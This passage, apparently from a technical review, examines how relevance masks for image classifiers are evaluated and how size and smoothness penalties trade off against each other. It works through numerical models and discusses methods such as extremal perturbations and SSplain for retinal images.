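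In their ablation, combining the sparsity limit with the total variation penalty gave the best value on this score. That is weak evidence of a better explanation, because the total variation penalty itself pushes the mask towards connected groups of pixels. The combination also raised the classifier's accuracy in the insertion test and lowered it in the deletion test. Both changes are improvements that smoothness alone does not guarantee.

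The same caution applies whenever a method's objective resembles the test. Infidelity is an extreme case because a formula gives the map that minimises it for any chosen set of perturbations. If every perturbation blanks out one pixel, the best map assigns each pixel its score drop divided by its brightness. This map has zero infidelity, but it can be useless for predicting how the score changes when several pixels are blanked out together. *DeepFaith* (2025) combines several such metrics into one objective, so an independent check of its maps would need a metric outside that objective.

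On some metrics, a useless map can get the best score, and no optimiser is needed to find it. Average drop multiplies the image by the relevance map and measures how far the class score falls. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so the drop is zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that a plainly wrong map called Fake-CAM can outperform the best methods on existing metrics.

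### Randomising the classifier's weights

A tidy, object-shaped map may get its shape from the image alone. An edge detector, for example, draws a clear outline of a dog without using the classifier. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for this that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces the classifier's trained weights with random values, either in one layer at a time or in successively more layers, and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't explain what the classifier has learned. A companion test trains a classifier on images with shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

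Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation and deconvolution as gradient-based methods that failed the weight test, while plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad passed. So some of the more orderly maps did not depend on the classifier, even though the noisier ones did. Sarpong and Commey stress that the test's outcome also depends on the implementation, the network and the data.

A strong roughness penalty makes an optimised mask smooth even for a classifier with random weights, so the test should measure whether the high values move rather than whether the mask looks less orderly. Many photographs have their main object in the centre, though, and two broad, central masks will overlap a good deal whatever the classifier does.

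Passing is a minimum requirement. A program that returned fresh random noise every time would pass, because its maps would always change.

### How far the scores agree

A preservation test keeps only the pixels that a mask marks, and a deletion test removes them. Both tests can be correct and still rank two equally large masks in opposite orders. Suppose a picture shows two dogs, and a classifier outputs "dog" whenever both eyes of at least one dog are visible. One mask marks both eyes of the left dog. The classifier outputs "dog" if only these eyes are visible, but it also does so if they are removed, because the right dog's eyes remain. The other mask marks one eye of each dog. The classifier stops outputting "dog" if only these eyes are visible, and also if they are removed. The first mask therefore does better on the preservation test, and the second does better on the deletion test.

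Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of infidelity, a preservation score and a deletion score. They trace the disagreement to three choices: which edited inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that better measurement can't settle these choices, so researchers have to justify them by what the explanation is for. For example, a hospital would use preservation to test whether a printed character is enough to trigger a diagnosis, and deletion to test whether removing the character would change the diagnosis.

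*DocXEval* (2026) compared how different metrics rank explanation methods for models that read documents. Five metrics, including the AOPC and a sufficiency score, correlated strongly with one another. A sixth correlated moderately with those five (about 0.5 to 0.65), and two more did not correlate with the others. The strong correlations are less reassuring if those metrics remove parts of the input in similar ways, because they would then share artifacts. Documents also differ from photographs, so the figures may not apply to image masks.

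For image classifiers, the results are less encouraging. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found weak correlations between popular metrics, with the top method on one often at the bottom on another. In the 2025 survey, insertion, deletion and two other removal tests, including ROAR, also rank the methods differently. In the bird experiment by Gomez and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ did best on deletion, Score-CAM on insertion and RISE on the correlation between relevance and score drop, while Ablation-CAM produced the most concentrated maps. Some margins are small (0.27 against 0.26 for insertion), and the published table gives no error estimates, so part of this disagreement may be due to chance.

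High scores don't guarantee a useful explanation either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric were all poor predictors of how much the maps helped people in practice. One of its three data sets adds little support for this result, because none of the methods helped people there.

### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey (2026) present their ten-item checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers feature attribution in general, but most of it applies directly to masks. Under the checklist, authors should state which classifier and output they explain, since a mask for the class probability can differ from one for the raw score. They should say whether a feature is a pixel or a larger patch, and whether they smoothed, thresholded or rescaled the map before showing it. They should also specify the replacement content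 and how they sampled it, the approximations and random seeds they used, and which mathematical guarantees the method has.

The checklist requires the results of at least one randomisation test, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric as evidence, along with the known failure modes that could apply. One of its examples, for a gradient-based method, lists a blurred reference image with a blur width of 30 pixels, 200 integration steps, an insertion score of 0.74, and a stability figure with the size of the image change it refers to.

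Sarpong and Commey also set conditions for saying that two methods disagree. The methods must explain the same output, use features of the same size and comparable replacement content, and have small approximation errors. Otherwise the difference may come from the set-up rather than the classifier.

The checklist has no item for a concentration score or a spatial smoothness score. The stability metric can't replace them because it compares maps of different images. The checklist also omits the weights on mask size and roughness. Two authors could complete all ten items in the same way and still publish very different masks of the same photograph.

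## Where the two goals conflict

Separating supporting pixels from the rest conflicts with spatial smoothness when the supporting pixels form a rough pattern. A mask that marks exactly those pixels is equally rough, so a smoother mask has to omit some of them or include other pixels.

### A price for pixels and a price for borders

The model is an illustration, not a description of a real classifier. Every mask value is 0 or 1. Each supporting pixel adds e to the class score if the mask marks it, these contributions add up, and all other pixels add nothing. Each marked pixel costs λ, and each pair of neighbouring pixels with different mask values costs β. The number of such pairs is the border length of the marked region. Marking a region of supporting pixels therefore improves the objective if

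(e − λ) · area > β · border length

With e = 1.5, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, each supporting pixel is worth 1 after subtracting its size cost.

| Supporting pixels | Area | Border length | Value before border cost | Border cost | In the best mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 square | 9 | 12 | 9 | 7.2 | yes |
| 10×10 square | 100 | 40 | 100 | 24 | yes |
| Line, 1 pixel wide and 100 long | 100 | 202 | 100 | 121.2 | no |
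| Ten separate 2×2 blocks | 40 | 80 | 40 | 48 | no |

The line contributes 150 to the score and the 3×3 square only 13.5, yet the best mask includes the square and omits the line. Marking part of the line doesn't help, because each further pixel contributes 1 but adds 1.2 to the border penalty. If the line were two pixels wide, each further step along it would contribute 2 and still add only 1.2 to the penalty, so the best mask would include the line if it were at least four pixels long.

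The border penalty can also make the best mask include irrelevant pixels. Suppose two 4×4 blocks of supporting pixels sit side by side with a one-pixel gap between them. Their border lengths add up to 32. Filling the gap turns them into a 4×9 rectangle with a border length of 26, which lowers the border penalty by 6β = 3.6 but adds 4λ = 2 for the four irrelevant pixels in the gap. The best mask therefore includes those pixels. If the gap were two pixels wide, filling it would lower the border penalty by 2.4 but add 4 for the irrelevant pixels, so the blocks would stay separate.

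Lowering β would keep the line in the mask. At β = 0.4, the line's border penalty is only 80.8, while an isolated pixel is worth 1 and has a penalty of 1.6, so it still stays out. But this works only if the irrelevant pixels can't raise the score much. The line has 2.02 border pairs per marked pixel, and static that marks a random half of all pixels has about 2. If the static creates an artifact that raises the score by as much per pixel as the real evidence does, no value of β keeps the line and removes the static.

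Real class scores don't add up pixel by pixel. Fong and colleagues tested a weaker assumption, that the best mask of a larger size scores at least as high as the best mask of a smaller size. It held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tried only six sizes, from 5% to 80% of the image, and compared only those smaller than the size that restores the original score. If a mask covering 10% of the image was enough to restore it, only the 5% mask remained, and the test couldn't fail because there was no other mask to compare it with.

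### A limit on how fast the mask may change

A penalty on borders still allows sharp borders. Other methods limit how much the mask can change from one pixel to the next. For example, Fong and colleagues prove that a mask built by taking the maximum of overlapping smooth bumps can't change faster than the bumps do.

Suppose the mask value may change by at most 0.1 per pixel of distance. If one pixel has the value 1, a pixel at distance d must have a value of at least 1 − 0.1d, so the mask can't reach 0 less than 10 pixels away. The smallest possible mask is a cone of height 1 and radius 10. Its size is about π × 10²/3, or 105, although only one pixel is supporting.

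Across the 100-pixel line, the mask's values rise from 0.1 to 1 and fall again, adding up to 10. The whole mask has a size of about 1,100, including the rounded ends. The line covers only 0.2% of a 224×224 image, but a mask limited to 2% of the image couldn't give every pixel on the line the value 1. The effect is much smaller for a 100×100 square, whose mask has a size of about 11,900, only 19% more than the number of supporting pixels.

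A threshold just below 1 would recover the line from this mask. However, the optimisation does little to force the peak exactly onto the line. If the peak is one pixel off, the line still has a mask value of 0.9, and the class score may hardly change.

### When the goals are compatible

The conflict is small for compact evidence, because area grows faster than border length. In the model, an n×n square of supporting pixels has a value of n² and a border penalty of 2.4n. The penalty is 24% of the value for a 10×10 square but only 2.4% for a 100×100 square. A mask for a photograph of one large object may therefore be both smooth and accurate if the classifier uses most of the object.

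The conflict also depends on how smoothness is defined. If a mask counts as smooth when it consists of flat regions, with no penalty for jumps between them, then a mask that marks exactly the line is smooth. But a mask with four isolated pixels set to one is also smooth, so this definition does not prevent artifacts. Absolute total variation avoids the conflict over blurred edges but not the one over thin shapes.

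*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* uses total variation instead of Gaussian blurring because strong blurring can spread the mask's borders and remove important detail. But its formula squares the differences, so it still favours gradual borders over sharp ones.

### Thin, scattered and overlapping evidence

Thin structures cause the most familiar conflict. Researchers in image segmentation, where the task is to outline an object, have long known that penalizing border length can damage long, narrow shapes. *Submodularization for Quadratic Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (2013) calls this effect short-cutting, because the program shortens an elongated structure to avoid a large border penalty. Its example is an angiogram, an X-ray image of blood vessels. *Unbiased Shape Compactness for Segmentation* (2017) describes a related bias towards small regions,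 which makes a standard method mark too little of the oesophagus in a CT scan. Increasing the border penalty in that example produces compact regions but makes the segmentation much less accurate.

When a segmentation mask omits a thin structure, comparing it with an expert's outline reveals the omission. Relevance masks normally have no such outline, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the classifier uses, so one that omits a thin structure may still look reasonable.

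When Sunger and colleagues applied the smooth-mask method of Fong and colleagues to one eye image, it selected thickened retinal vessels, but in disconnected pieces. The set-up may have contributed to this. Sunger and colleagues limited the mask to half as many pixels as the vessels contain, and a smooth mask has to use some of those pixels on the background beside the vessels. They also displayed only the top 5% of pixels, which can break up a region that is connected in the full mask.

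The paper's own method allows non-zero mask values only on vessel pixels, so the mask can't spread into the background. Its border penalty is also very low, at 0.00001. The border of a vessel one pixel wide and 100 pixels long adds only 0.002 to the loss, about as much as a fall in the class probability from 0.900 to 0.898. Very little evidence is therefore enough to keep a vessel in the mask.

Small separate parts are a problem even when there are many of them. In the model, a hundred 2×2 blocks would contribute 600 to the score, but the best mask would still omit them all if they were far apart, because each block's contribution has to outweigh the penalty for its own border. Under the limit of 0.1 per pixel, a single 2×2 block needs a mask size of about 126, so ten blocks, which contain only 40 supporting pixels, need about 1,260.

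The third difficult case is relevant texture that lies over irrelevant texture. Suppose a harp has ten strings, each one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, with one-pixel gaps that show the player's clothes. The strings are the only evidence. Marking just the strings adds 200 to the mask's value, but the border penalty subtracts 252. Marking the whole 19×20 area also adds 200, but subtracts only 90 for the 180 irrelevant pixels and 46.8 for the border, for a total of 63.2. The best mask therefore covers the clothes in the gaps as well as the strings. If the gaps are two pixels wide, marking the whole area also gives a negative total, and the best mask is empty.

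Limiting how quickly the mask can change has a similar effect. If its value can change by at most 0.1 per pixel, the clothes between two fully marked strings have a mask value of at least 0.9.

Kolek and colleagues found this problem in real photographs. Besides the harp, they show a throne. The smooth mask gives only the rough location of part of the throne, while the edge-and-texture mask separates it from the surrounding decorations. Across 500 photographs, smooth masks had lower conciseness-preciseness scores than edge-and-texture masks, with similar results whether the smooth masks covered 5%, 10% or 20% of the image. Unsmoothed pixel masks have high entropy-based scores but contain many artificial edges.

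### What the weights mean

The best mask includes the line at β = 0.4 but not at β = 0.6, and neither the image nor the classifier determines which value is right. For this reason, Fong and colleagues object that the class score, the mask size and the roughness are "not commensurate", so it is unclear what trade-off the objective makes.

λ and β can be read as how much score the mask must gain for each pixel and each unit of border. This makes the weights interpretable, but it doesn't justify any particular values for them.

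The rates also depend on the scale of the score, which can be arbitrary. Suppose a second classifier outputs the first one's class scores multiplied by 1.2. The same class still scores highest, so both classifiers make the same decision on every image. But e rises from 1.5 to 1.8, which makes the line worth 130, more than the border penalty of 121.2. With the same weights, the best mask now includes the line, so two classifiers that always agree can get different explanations.

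Using class probabilities avoids some of this arbitrariness, since they always run from 0 to 1. But it doesn't determine how much probability a pixel or a unit of border is worth, and these weights still have to change with the mask's resolution.

Equal weights are no more neutral, because a weight's effect depends on how the loss is calculated. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* gives all five parts of its training loss the same weight, but its smoothness loss averages the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. On a 224×224 mask, random static adds about 1 to this loss, a sharp 100×100 square adds 0.008, and the 100-pixel line adds 0.004. If the loss summed the squared differences instead, the line would add 202 at the same weight.

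Dabkowski and Gal report a weight of 10 for the sum of squared differences and 0.001 for the mean mask value. If we take these weights literally, the roughness of a sharp 25×25 square in their 56×56 mask adds 1,000 to the loss, whereas marking the entire image adds 0.001. The best mask would then be close to uniform. Their published masks are sharp and selective, so they probably scaled the terms differently.

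In an example from Suhail and colleagues, high weights on both size and roughness produce a mask that isolates a small part of a dog. With weaker penalties the mask covers more of the dog, and with no size penalty it covers the whole dog, much like a segmentation mask. Depending on the weights, a reader could conclude that the classifier relies on one detail or on the whole animal. In another example, the mask includes a dog's leash, which they interpret as a shortcut that the classifier learned from its training data. That interpretation would be more convincing if the leash stayed in the mask over a wide range of weights.

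Fong and colleagues address the problem by fixing the mask size and restricting the choice to smooth masks, which leaves only the score to maximise.

### What smoothing costs and repairs in experiments

Dabkowski and Gal partly blame the roughness penalty for the blurriness of masks optimised image by image. In an early comparison, they tested how well masks locate objects by drawing the smallest box around all pixels with a mask value above 0.5 and comparing it with a hand-drawn box. On GoogLeNet, the sharper masks from Dabkowski and Gal's trained network had an error rate of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's per-image masks and 46.3% for a fixed central box covering half the image. However, the two mask methods differ in much more than smoothness, and locating an object is not the same as finding the pixels the classifier uses.

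*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) isolates the effect of smoothing better because it blurs finished gradient maps. It uses two tests that place several images in a grid and measure how much of the relevance falls in the correct cell. On the first test, GridPG, a Gaussian blur often improved the results considerably, especially for networks without batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. The blur did not improve the results for one kind of map on a ResNet18, which has these layers.

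The paper's explanation is that blurring summarises the effect of a small area and reduces noise. If a test counts only positive relevance, blurring can also remove false evidence by averaging neighbouring values of +1 and −1 to about 0. But blurring can correct noise inside a region and still create errors at its border. On the second test, DiFull, it lowered the scores somewhat because relevance leaked into neighbouring cells.

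De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025) study a different task, few-shot segmentation, in *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*. The model receives a few example images with an object outlined and must outline the same kind of object in a new image. Their relevance maps show which pixels of the example images influenced the result. To test a map, they keep the most relevant 1% of those pixels, set the rest to zero, and measure how many percentage points of segmentation accuracy the model loses.

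Grouping pixels into regions improved the results. With five example images from the Pascal data set, the loss for the DCAMA model was 45.01 points with integrated gradients, a pixel-by-pixel method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual one. The loss was 26.25 points with XRAI, which combines such gradients over regions. For SANSA, a newer model, the loss was 61.66 points with integrated gradients and 23.00 with XRAI. But this test, like the insertion score, may favour grouped pixels because they keep some of their context.

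An ablation in the same work separates two uses of smoothing. The method of De Marinis and colleagues first computes a relevance map from the similarities between the example images and the new one. It then uses the outline of the object in each example to set the sign, positive inside and negative outside. In the ablation, they smoothed this outline rather than the relevance map. A separate control used the same blur without the outline or the signs, so the blur apparently acted on the relevance map itself.

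| Version, for DCAMA with five Pascal examples | Accuracy loss in points (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No outline, no blur | 13.78 |
| No outline, with blur | 12.12 |
| Yes-or-no outline | 12.01 |
| Blurred outline | 13.90 |
| Widened, then blurred outline | 11.56 |

Blurring without the outline reduced the loss by 1.66 points, but blurring the outline increased it by 1.89. De Marinis and colleagues attribute the increase to small objects, whose pixels lose positive weight when the outline fades into the background. One would expect this kind of damage for small separate parts.

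Widening the outline before blurring it more than made up for the damage. The procedure expands the object by 3 pixels in every direction, five times, so that small objects keep their positive weight after the blur. This expansion also counts a 15-pixel strip of background as part of the object before the blur is applied. That makes sense if the model's internal features extend past the object's edge, as De Marinis and colleagues argue, but it would be a poor way to show exactly where the evidence ends.

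The final version scores only 0.45 points higher than the plain yes-or-no outline, for one model on one data set. De Marinis and colleagues call the differences small and say they chose the smoothed version mainly because its maps look more coherent. The ablation is weak evidence that smoothing improves accuracy, but it shows that the result can depend on what is smoothed and on how small the objects are.

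## Setting size and smoothness as separate constraints

A researcher can set limits that the mask must meet and optimise whatever is left, instead of choosing a weight for every property. Fong and colleagues' method, extremal perturbations, constrains both size and smoothness, so only the class score remains to be maximised. Sunger and colleagues limit the number of marked pixels but still penalise roughness, and allow the mask to mark only blood vessels.

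### Extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues start by fixing the area a, the fraction of the image that the mask keeps. For each a, they look for

m_a = the mask with area a in the set M that gives the highest class score

where M contains only masks with a guaranteed level of smoothness. They then increase a until the score reaches a threshold Φ₀:

a* = the smallest a for which the image masked with m_a scores at least Φ₀

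Their threshold is the score of the unedited image, and they try areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The score, size and roughness still have no common unit, but there is no need to convert between them, because the masks being compared have the same size and come from the same smooth set.

Fong and colleagues enforce a mask's area by sorting its values and comparing them with those of a binary mask of area a. When sorted, the binary mask is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, with the ones making up a fraction a of the total. The penalty R is the sum of the squared differences between the two sorted lists.

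For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros and two ones. Suppose the mask values, in image order, are 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.

| Rank from lowest | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

R is 0.28, even though the values add up to 2. A uniform mask of 0.2 also adds up to 2, but its R is 1.6. The sorted penalty therefore favours sharp masks, whereas a budget on the sum does not. The penalty pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the rest towards 0, wherever they are in the image. If the classifier's output depends on the pixel at 0.3, the score term can raise that pixel's value above 0.6, and the penalty then pushes it towards 1 instead of 0.

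The program maximises the score minus λR, so it again has a weight, λ. Fong and colleagues argue that λ needs no tuning because one can make it as large as the computation allows. They start it at 300 and double it twice during the run. If a mask could meet the target exactly, R would fall to 0 and a larger λ would make no difference.

But a smooth mask can't jump from 0 to 1, so part of R always remains. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi show this in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* and consider the remainder beneficial because it favours compact masks with short borders. The remainder is in effect a penalty on border length. If the mask falls from 1 to 0 in a straight line over 12 pixels, each pixel of border length adds about 1 to R. A 100×100 square then has an R of about 400, while four separate 50×50 squares with the same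 total area have about 800.

A larger λ therefore favours the single square more strongly. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the published implementation, averages the squared differences over the mask and raises λ from 300 to about 4,900 over its default 800 steps. On a 224×224 image, the extra border of the four squares adds a penalty equal to about 1.8 points of class score at the start and 29 at the end. In the earlier faint-pattern example, a fall of only 5 in the log-odds took the class probability from 99% to about 40%. The method removes the explicit roughness weight but still puts scattered evidence at a disadvantage.

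The sorted penalty also makes a mask fill its whole target area, even if a smaller one would do. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which explains video classifiers, proves that the gap between the mask's area and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. It proposes a one-sided penalty that applies only when the mask exceeds the target. In extremal perturbations, filling the target area is intended, because the search over a is supposed to find the smallest sufficient area. It is more of a problem when someone computes a single mask at 20% and assumes that the classifier needs all of it.

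### Smooth masks that still reach 1

Fong and colleagues build a smooth mask m by spreading out the values of a coarse auxiliary mask m̄. Ordinary blurring spreads values by averaging them. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a single 1 in a row of zeros becomes ¼, ½, ¼, which halves its peak. An average can reach 1 only if every value that contributes to it is 1.

Their alternative, max-convolution, takes a maximum instead:

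m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

The kernel k is 1 at its centre and decreases with distance. With kernel values of ½, 1 and ½, the single 1 becomes ½, 1, ½, so its peak stays at 1.

The lemma has two parts. First, if k(0) = 1, the smooth mask m is at least as high as the auxiliary mask m̄ everywhere, so a value of 1 stays 1. Second, if k changes by at most K per pixel, so does m. The second part holds because the position v that gives the maximum at a pixel u is still available at any other pixel u′, so m(u′) is at least k(u′ − v)·m̄(v). The drop from m(u) to m(u′) is therefore at most the drop in the kernel times m̄(v). Since m̄(v) is at most 1, the mask falls no faster than the kernel.

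Fong and colleagues note that ordinary blurring limits the mask's rate of change in a similar way. Unlike blurring, max-convolution preserves the peaks, but it enlarges the marked area. In the example, the max-convolved values add up to 2, while the blurred values still add up to 1.

A true maximum also passes the gradient to only one auxiliary value at a time, which slows the optimisation. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum, a weighted average in which each product p has weight exp(p/T), with 1/T about 20. For products of 1, 0.5 and 0, it gives 0.99998 rather than 1. The lemma applies to the true maximum, so its bound holds only approximately in practice.

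The kernel formula in the paper, exp(max{0, z − 1}²/4), where z is the distance from the centre, is almost certainly missing a minus sign. As printed, it equals 1 up to z = 1 and then grows, reaching 2.7 at z = 3. But the text describes a kernel that is flat in the middle and then decays, and the lemma requires values between 0 and 1. Facebook's code has the minus sign, with different constants. It uses exp(−2·max(z − 0.5, 0)²), where z is the distance divided by a width σ.

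The user still has to choose this width. The code's default is 21 pixels, which keeps the kernel flat for the first 10.5 pixels and lowers it to one half at about 23. A single auxiliary value of 1 therefore produces a disc about 46 pixels across with values of at least one half, covering about 3% of a 224×224 image. At this setting, a mask can't isolate a retinal vessel a few pixels wide. A narrower kernel would allow this but would also leave more room for artifacts, and the method includes no rule for choosing the width.

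*Extremal Contours* (2025) enforces a much stricter form of smoothness. Its mask is the inside of one closed curve around a movable centre. The curve is defined by 2K + 3 numbers, where K limits how finely it can bend. With K = 10, that makes 23 numbers, while Facebook's code uses 1,024 auxiliary values for a 224×224 image. The region is star-convex, so a straight line from the centre to any marked pixel stays inside it. This prevents speckle, but it also prevents the mask from outlining two separate objects or a branching vessel. The method also reintroduces the weights, one for the area and one for the shape of the curve.

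### Area curves and the pointing game

Optimising a mask for each area produces a curve of class score against area. For a photograph of a porcupine, Fong and colleagues find that keeping about 15% of the image gives a higher score than the whole photograph. At about 20%, deleting the marked region lowers the score about as much as blurring the whole image. The region at 20% therefore does well on both preservation and deletion, although they optimised it only for preservation.

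The masks also show which parts of an object are selected first. At an area of 5%, they cover a banjo's fretboard and an elephant's tusk, and at 20% they cover more of each object. In the supplement's ImageNet examples, the selected area is most often 10% or 20%, but it ranges from 5% for a mousetrap to 80% for a vulture.

The supplement also compares these masks with the 2017 masks of Fong and Vedaldi. The older masks mark only one connected region even when a photograph contains several objects of the class, whereas the new ones can mark each object. Some of the older masks are speckled or miss the object entirely. Fong and colleagues think the trade-off between the size and smoothness penalties is probably part of the reason. But they computed the new masks for VGG16 and the old ones for GoogLeNet, so some of the differences may come from the networks.

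The numerical comparison uses the pointing game, which counts how often the highest value of a relevance map lies on an object of the right class. The table gives the percentage of hits on all images in two data sets, PASCAL VOC (4,952 images) and COCO (about 50,000).

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
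| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE (random masks) | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations rank first in one column, second in another and third in the other two. That makes them competitive, but Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The test is also a weak measure of the masks themselves. A nearly binary mask has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues add up the masks for four areas and blur the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 9% of the image's shorter side, which would be about 20 pixels on a 224×224 image. A hit shows only that the map points to the object, not that it marks the pixels the classifier uses.

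### Whether a smaller mask could do as well

Fong and colleagues claim that if a mask m is smaller than m_a*, the image masked with m scores below the threshold. As printed, this covers every smaller mask, but their search supports only a much narrower claim.

A claim that a mask is the smallest possible can only apply to masks in the smooth set. If a classifier needs just four scattered pixels, a rough mask of size 4 restores the score, while any smooth mask that fully marks those pixels must be much larger. The smooth set is meant to exclude rough masks, some of which reach the threshold through artifacts, but it also excludes small rough masks that are correct.

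Even within the smooth set, the claim holds only if the program finds the best mask for each area. The class score of a neural network has many local maxima, so 1,600 gradient steps from one starting point aren't guaranteed to reach the highest one. A failure at 10% may mean that no mask of that size is sufficient, or that one exists and the program didn't find it.

The six areas leave gaps as well. If a* is 40%, the masks found at 5%, 10% and 20% fell short, but a 25% mask was not tested. Facebook's code also measures the area on a mask slightly larger than the image, then crops the margin before applying the mask. With the default settings, a 224×224 image has a 260×260 mask, so a mask with a nominal area of 10% can cover up to 13.5% of the image.

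The result shows that a smooth mask of about this size is sufficient, which sets an upper limit on the size needed. The threshold Φ₀ is also a choice. Requiring 90% of the original score instead of all of it would lower a* or leave it unchanged.

### SSplain: a limit on size, a penalty on roughness

Sunger and colleagues designed SSplain for retinal images in which earlier processing has left only the blood vessels on a black background. They posted the paper in December 2025, and it appeared at WACV 2026, a computer vision conference. SSplain looks for the mask m that minimises

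−log f_c(m·x) + λ · (total variation of m)

Here f_c is the probability of the correct class. The mask must meet three conditions: at most α of its values are non-zero, every value lies between 0 and 1, and every value is zero where the image is black. The replacement content is also black.

Since gradient descent can't handle a limit on the number of non-zero values directly, Sunger and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones. It works with three copies of the mask. M follows the classifier and the roughness penalty, M₁ obeys the size limit, and M₂ stays between 0 and 1. Two correction terms, U₁ and U₂, record how far the copies disagree. Each iteration has three steps:

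1. Use gradient descent to adjust M so that it lowers the loss and the roughness, while a penalty of (ρ/2)·‖M − Mᵢ + Uᵢ‖² for each copy pulls it towards M₁ and M₂.
2. Set M₁ to the α largest values of M + U₁ on the vessels and zero elsewhere. Set M₂ to M + U₂, with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.
3. Add ρ·(M − Mᵢ) to each correction Uᵢ, so that a lasting disagreement leads to a stronger pull.

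Suppose four vessel pixels have mask values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the limit is two pixels, and both corrections are 0. Then M₁ is (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0), and M₂ equals M. With ρ = 0.01, U₁ becomes (0, 0, 0.004, 0.002), and the next iteration lowers the third and fourth values. If the third pixel matters to the classifier, the loss may still raise its value above 0.7. M₁ then keeps the third pixel and sets the second to 0.

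The correction step looks too weak. For a penalty written in this form, standard ADMM adds the whole disagreement to Uᵢ, but the printed algorithm adds only ρ times that amount. With ρ = 0.01, the corrections build up 100 times more slowly. The algorithm also returns M, the copy that follows the classifier, instead of M₁, the copy that meets the size limit. After a fixed number of iterations, M may still exceed the "hard" limit of α non-zero values.

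### How SSplain compares with nine other methods

The data are 224×224 images, which a committee of three experts labeled with three levels of disease severity. Sunger and colleagues trained the classifier on 5,561 images and tested the explanations on 100. The classifier design has a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the three classes) of 91%. They set α to half the number of vessel pixels, ρ to 0.01 and λ to 0.00001, and ran 50 iterations.

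Four of the nine methods compared with SSplain use gradients (plain gradients, guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP), and three use perturbations (KernelSHAP, LIME and occlusion). The other two, input times gradient and extremal perturbations, are designed for sparsity or smoothness or produce it as a side effect. On average, SSplain had the highest accuracy in the insertion test, the lowest in the deletion test and the largest connected vessel segments. A version with an l1 limit came second, and extremal perturbations came third on everything except deletion. SSplain took about 30 seconds per image on a desktop processor, compared with 222 for extremal perturbations.

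However, most of the competing methods could mark the black background. Restoring a black pixel to a black image changes nothing, so any background pixel near the top of a ranking wastes a step. Suppose vessels fill 10% of the image. SSplain restores the whole vessel network with its top 10% of pixels. A method that splits its top 10% equally between vessels and background restores only half of the network, even if it ranks the vessel pixels perfectly. This lowers its insertion accuracy, shortens its connected segments, and leaves more of the vessels in place in the deletion test.

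Sunger and colleagues say that only input times gradient has a similar restriction, because multiplying by a black pixel gives zero. The usual form of integrated gradients also multiplies by the difference between the image and a baseline, so it would have the restriction too if the baseline were black. A simple correction for the remaining methods would be to set their maps to zero outside the vessels and repeat the tests, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

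Two of the paper's medical measures partly address the problem by comparing the restored pixels with maps of vessel curvature and vessel width, which doctors use to judge the disease. SSplain did better even when the methods had restored the same total brightness, so that background pixels no longer counted. Its objective includes neither measure. This result is better evidence than the insertion test that SSplain selects relevant vessels, although it shows agreement with doctors' criteria, not the classifier's.

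### Smoothing or the vessel restriction

According to *Supplementary Material for “SSplain”*, every version in the ablations kept the mask on the vessels, and only the size limit and the roughness penalty varied. The gains from combining the two suggest that both help when the mask is restricted to the vessels, but the ablations don't show how much of SSplain's advantage comes from that restriction.

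Smoothing contributes more than the small λ would suggest. The roughness penalty changes the gradient at a pixel by at most 4λ, or 0.00004. In the four-pixel example, the size limit changes the gradient at the pixel with value 0.4 by 0.004, a hundred times more. But Sunger and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each pixel's step by the typical size of its gradient. Where the loss and the limits add almost nothing to the gradient, even a tiny penalty can therefore move a mask value in nearly full-sized steps.

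One experiment removed the restriction, but it compared SSplain with extremal perturbations, not with the restricted version. Both methods started from a mask of all ones, had a target area of 5% and used black as the replacement. In the sample images, SSplain still marked vessels, while extremal perturbations also marked the background. Sunger and colleagues used pixel-by-pixel masks for both methods, which removes most of the smoothness that extremal perturbations normally guarantee.

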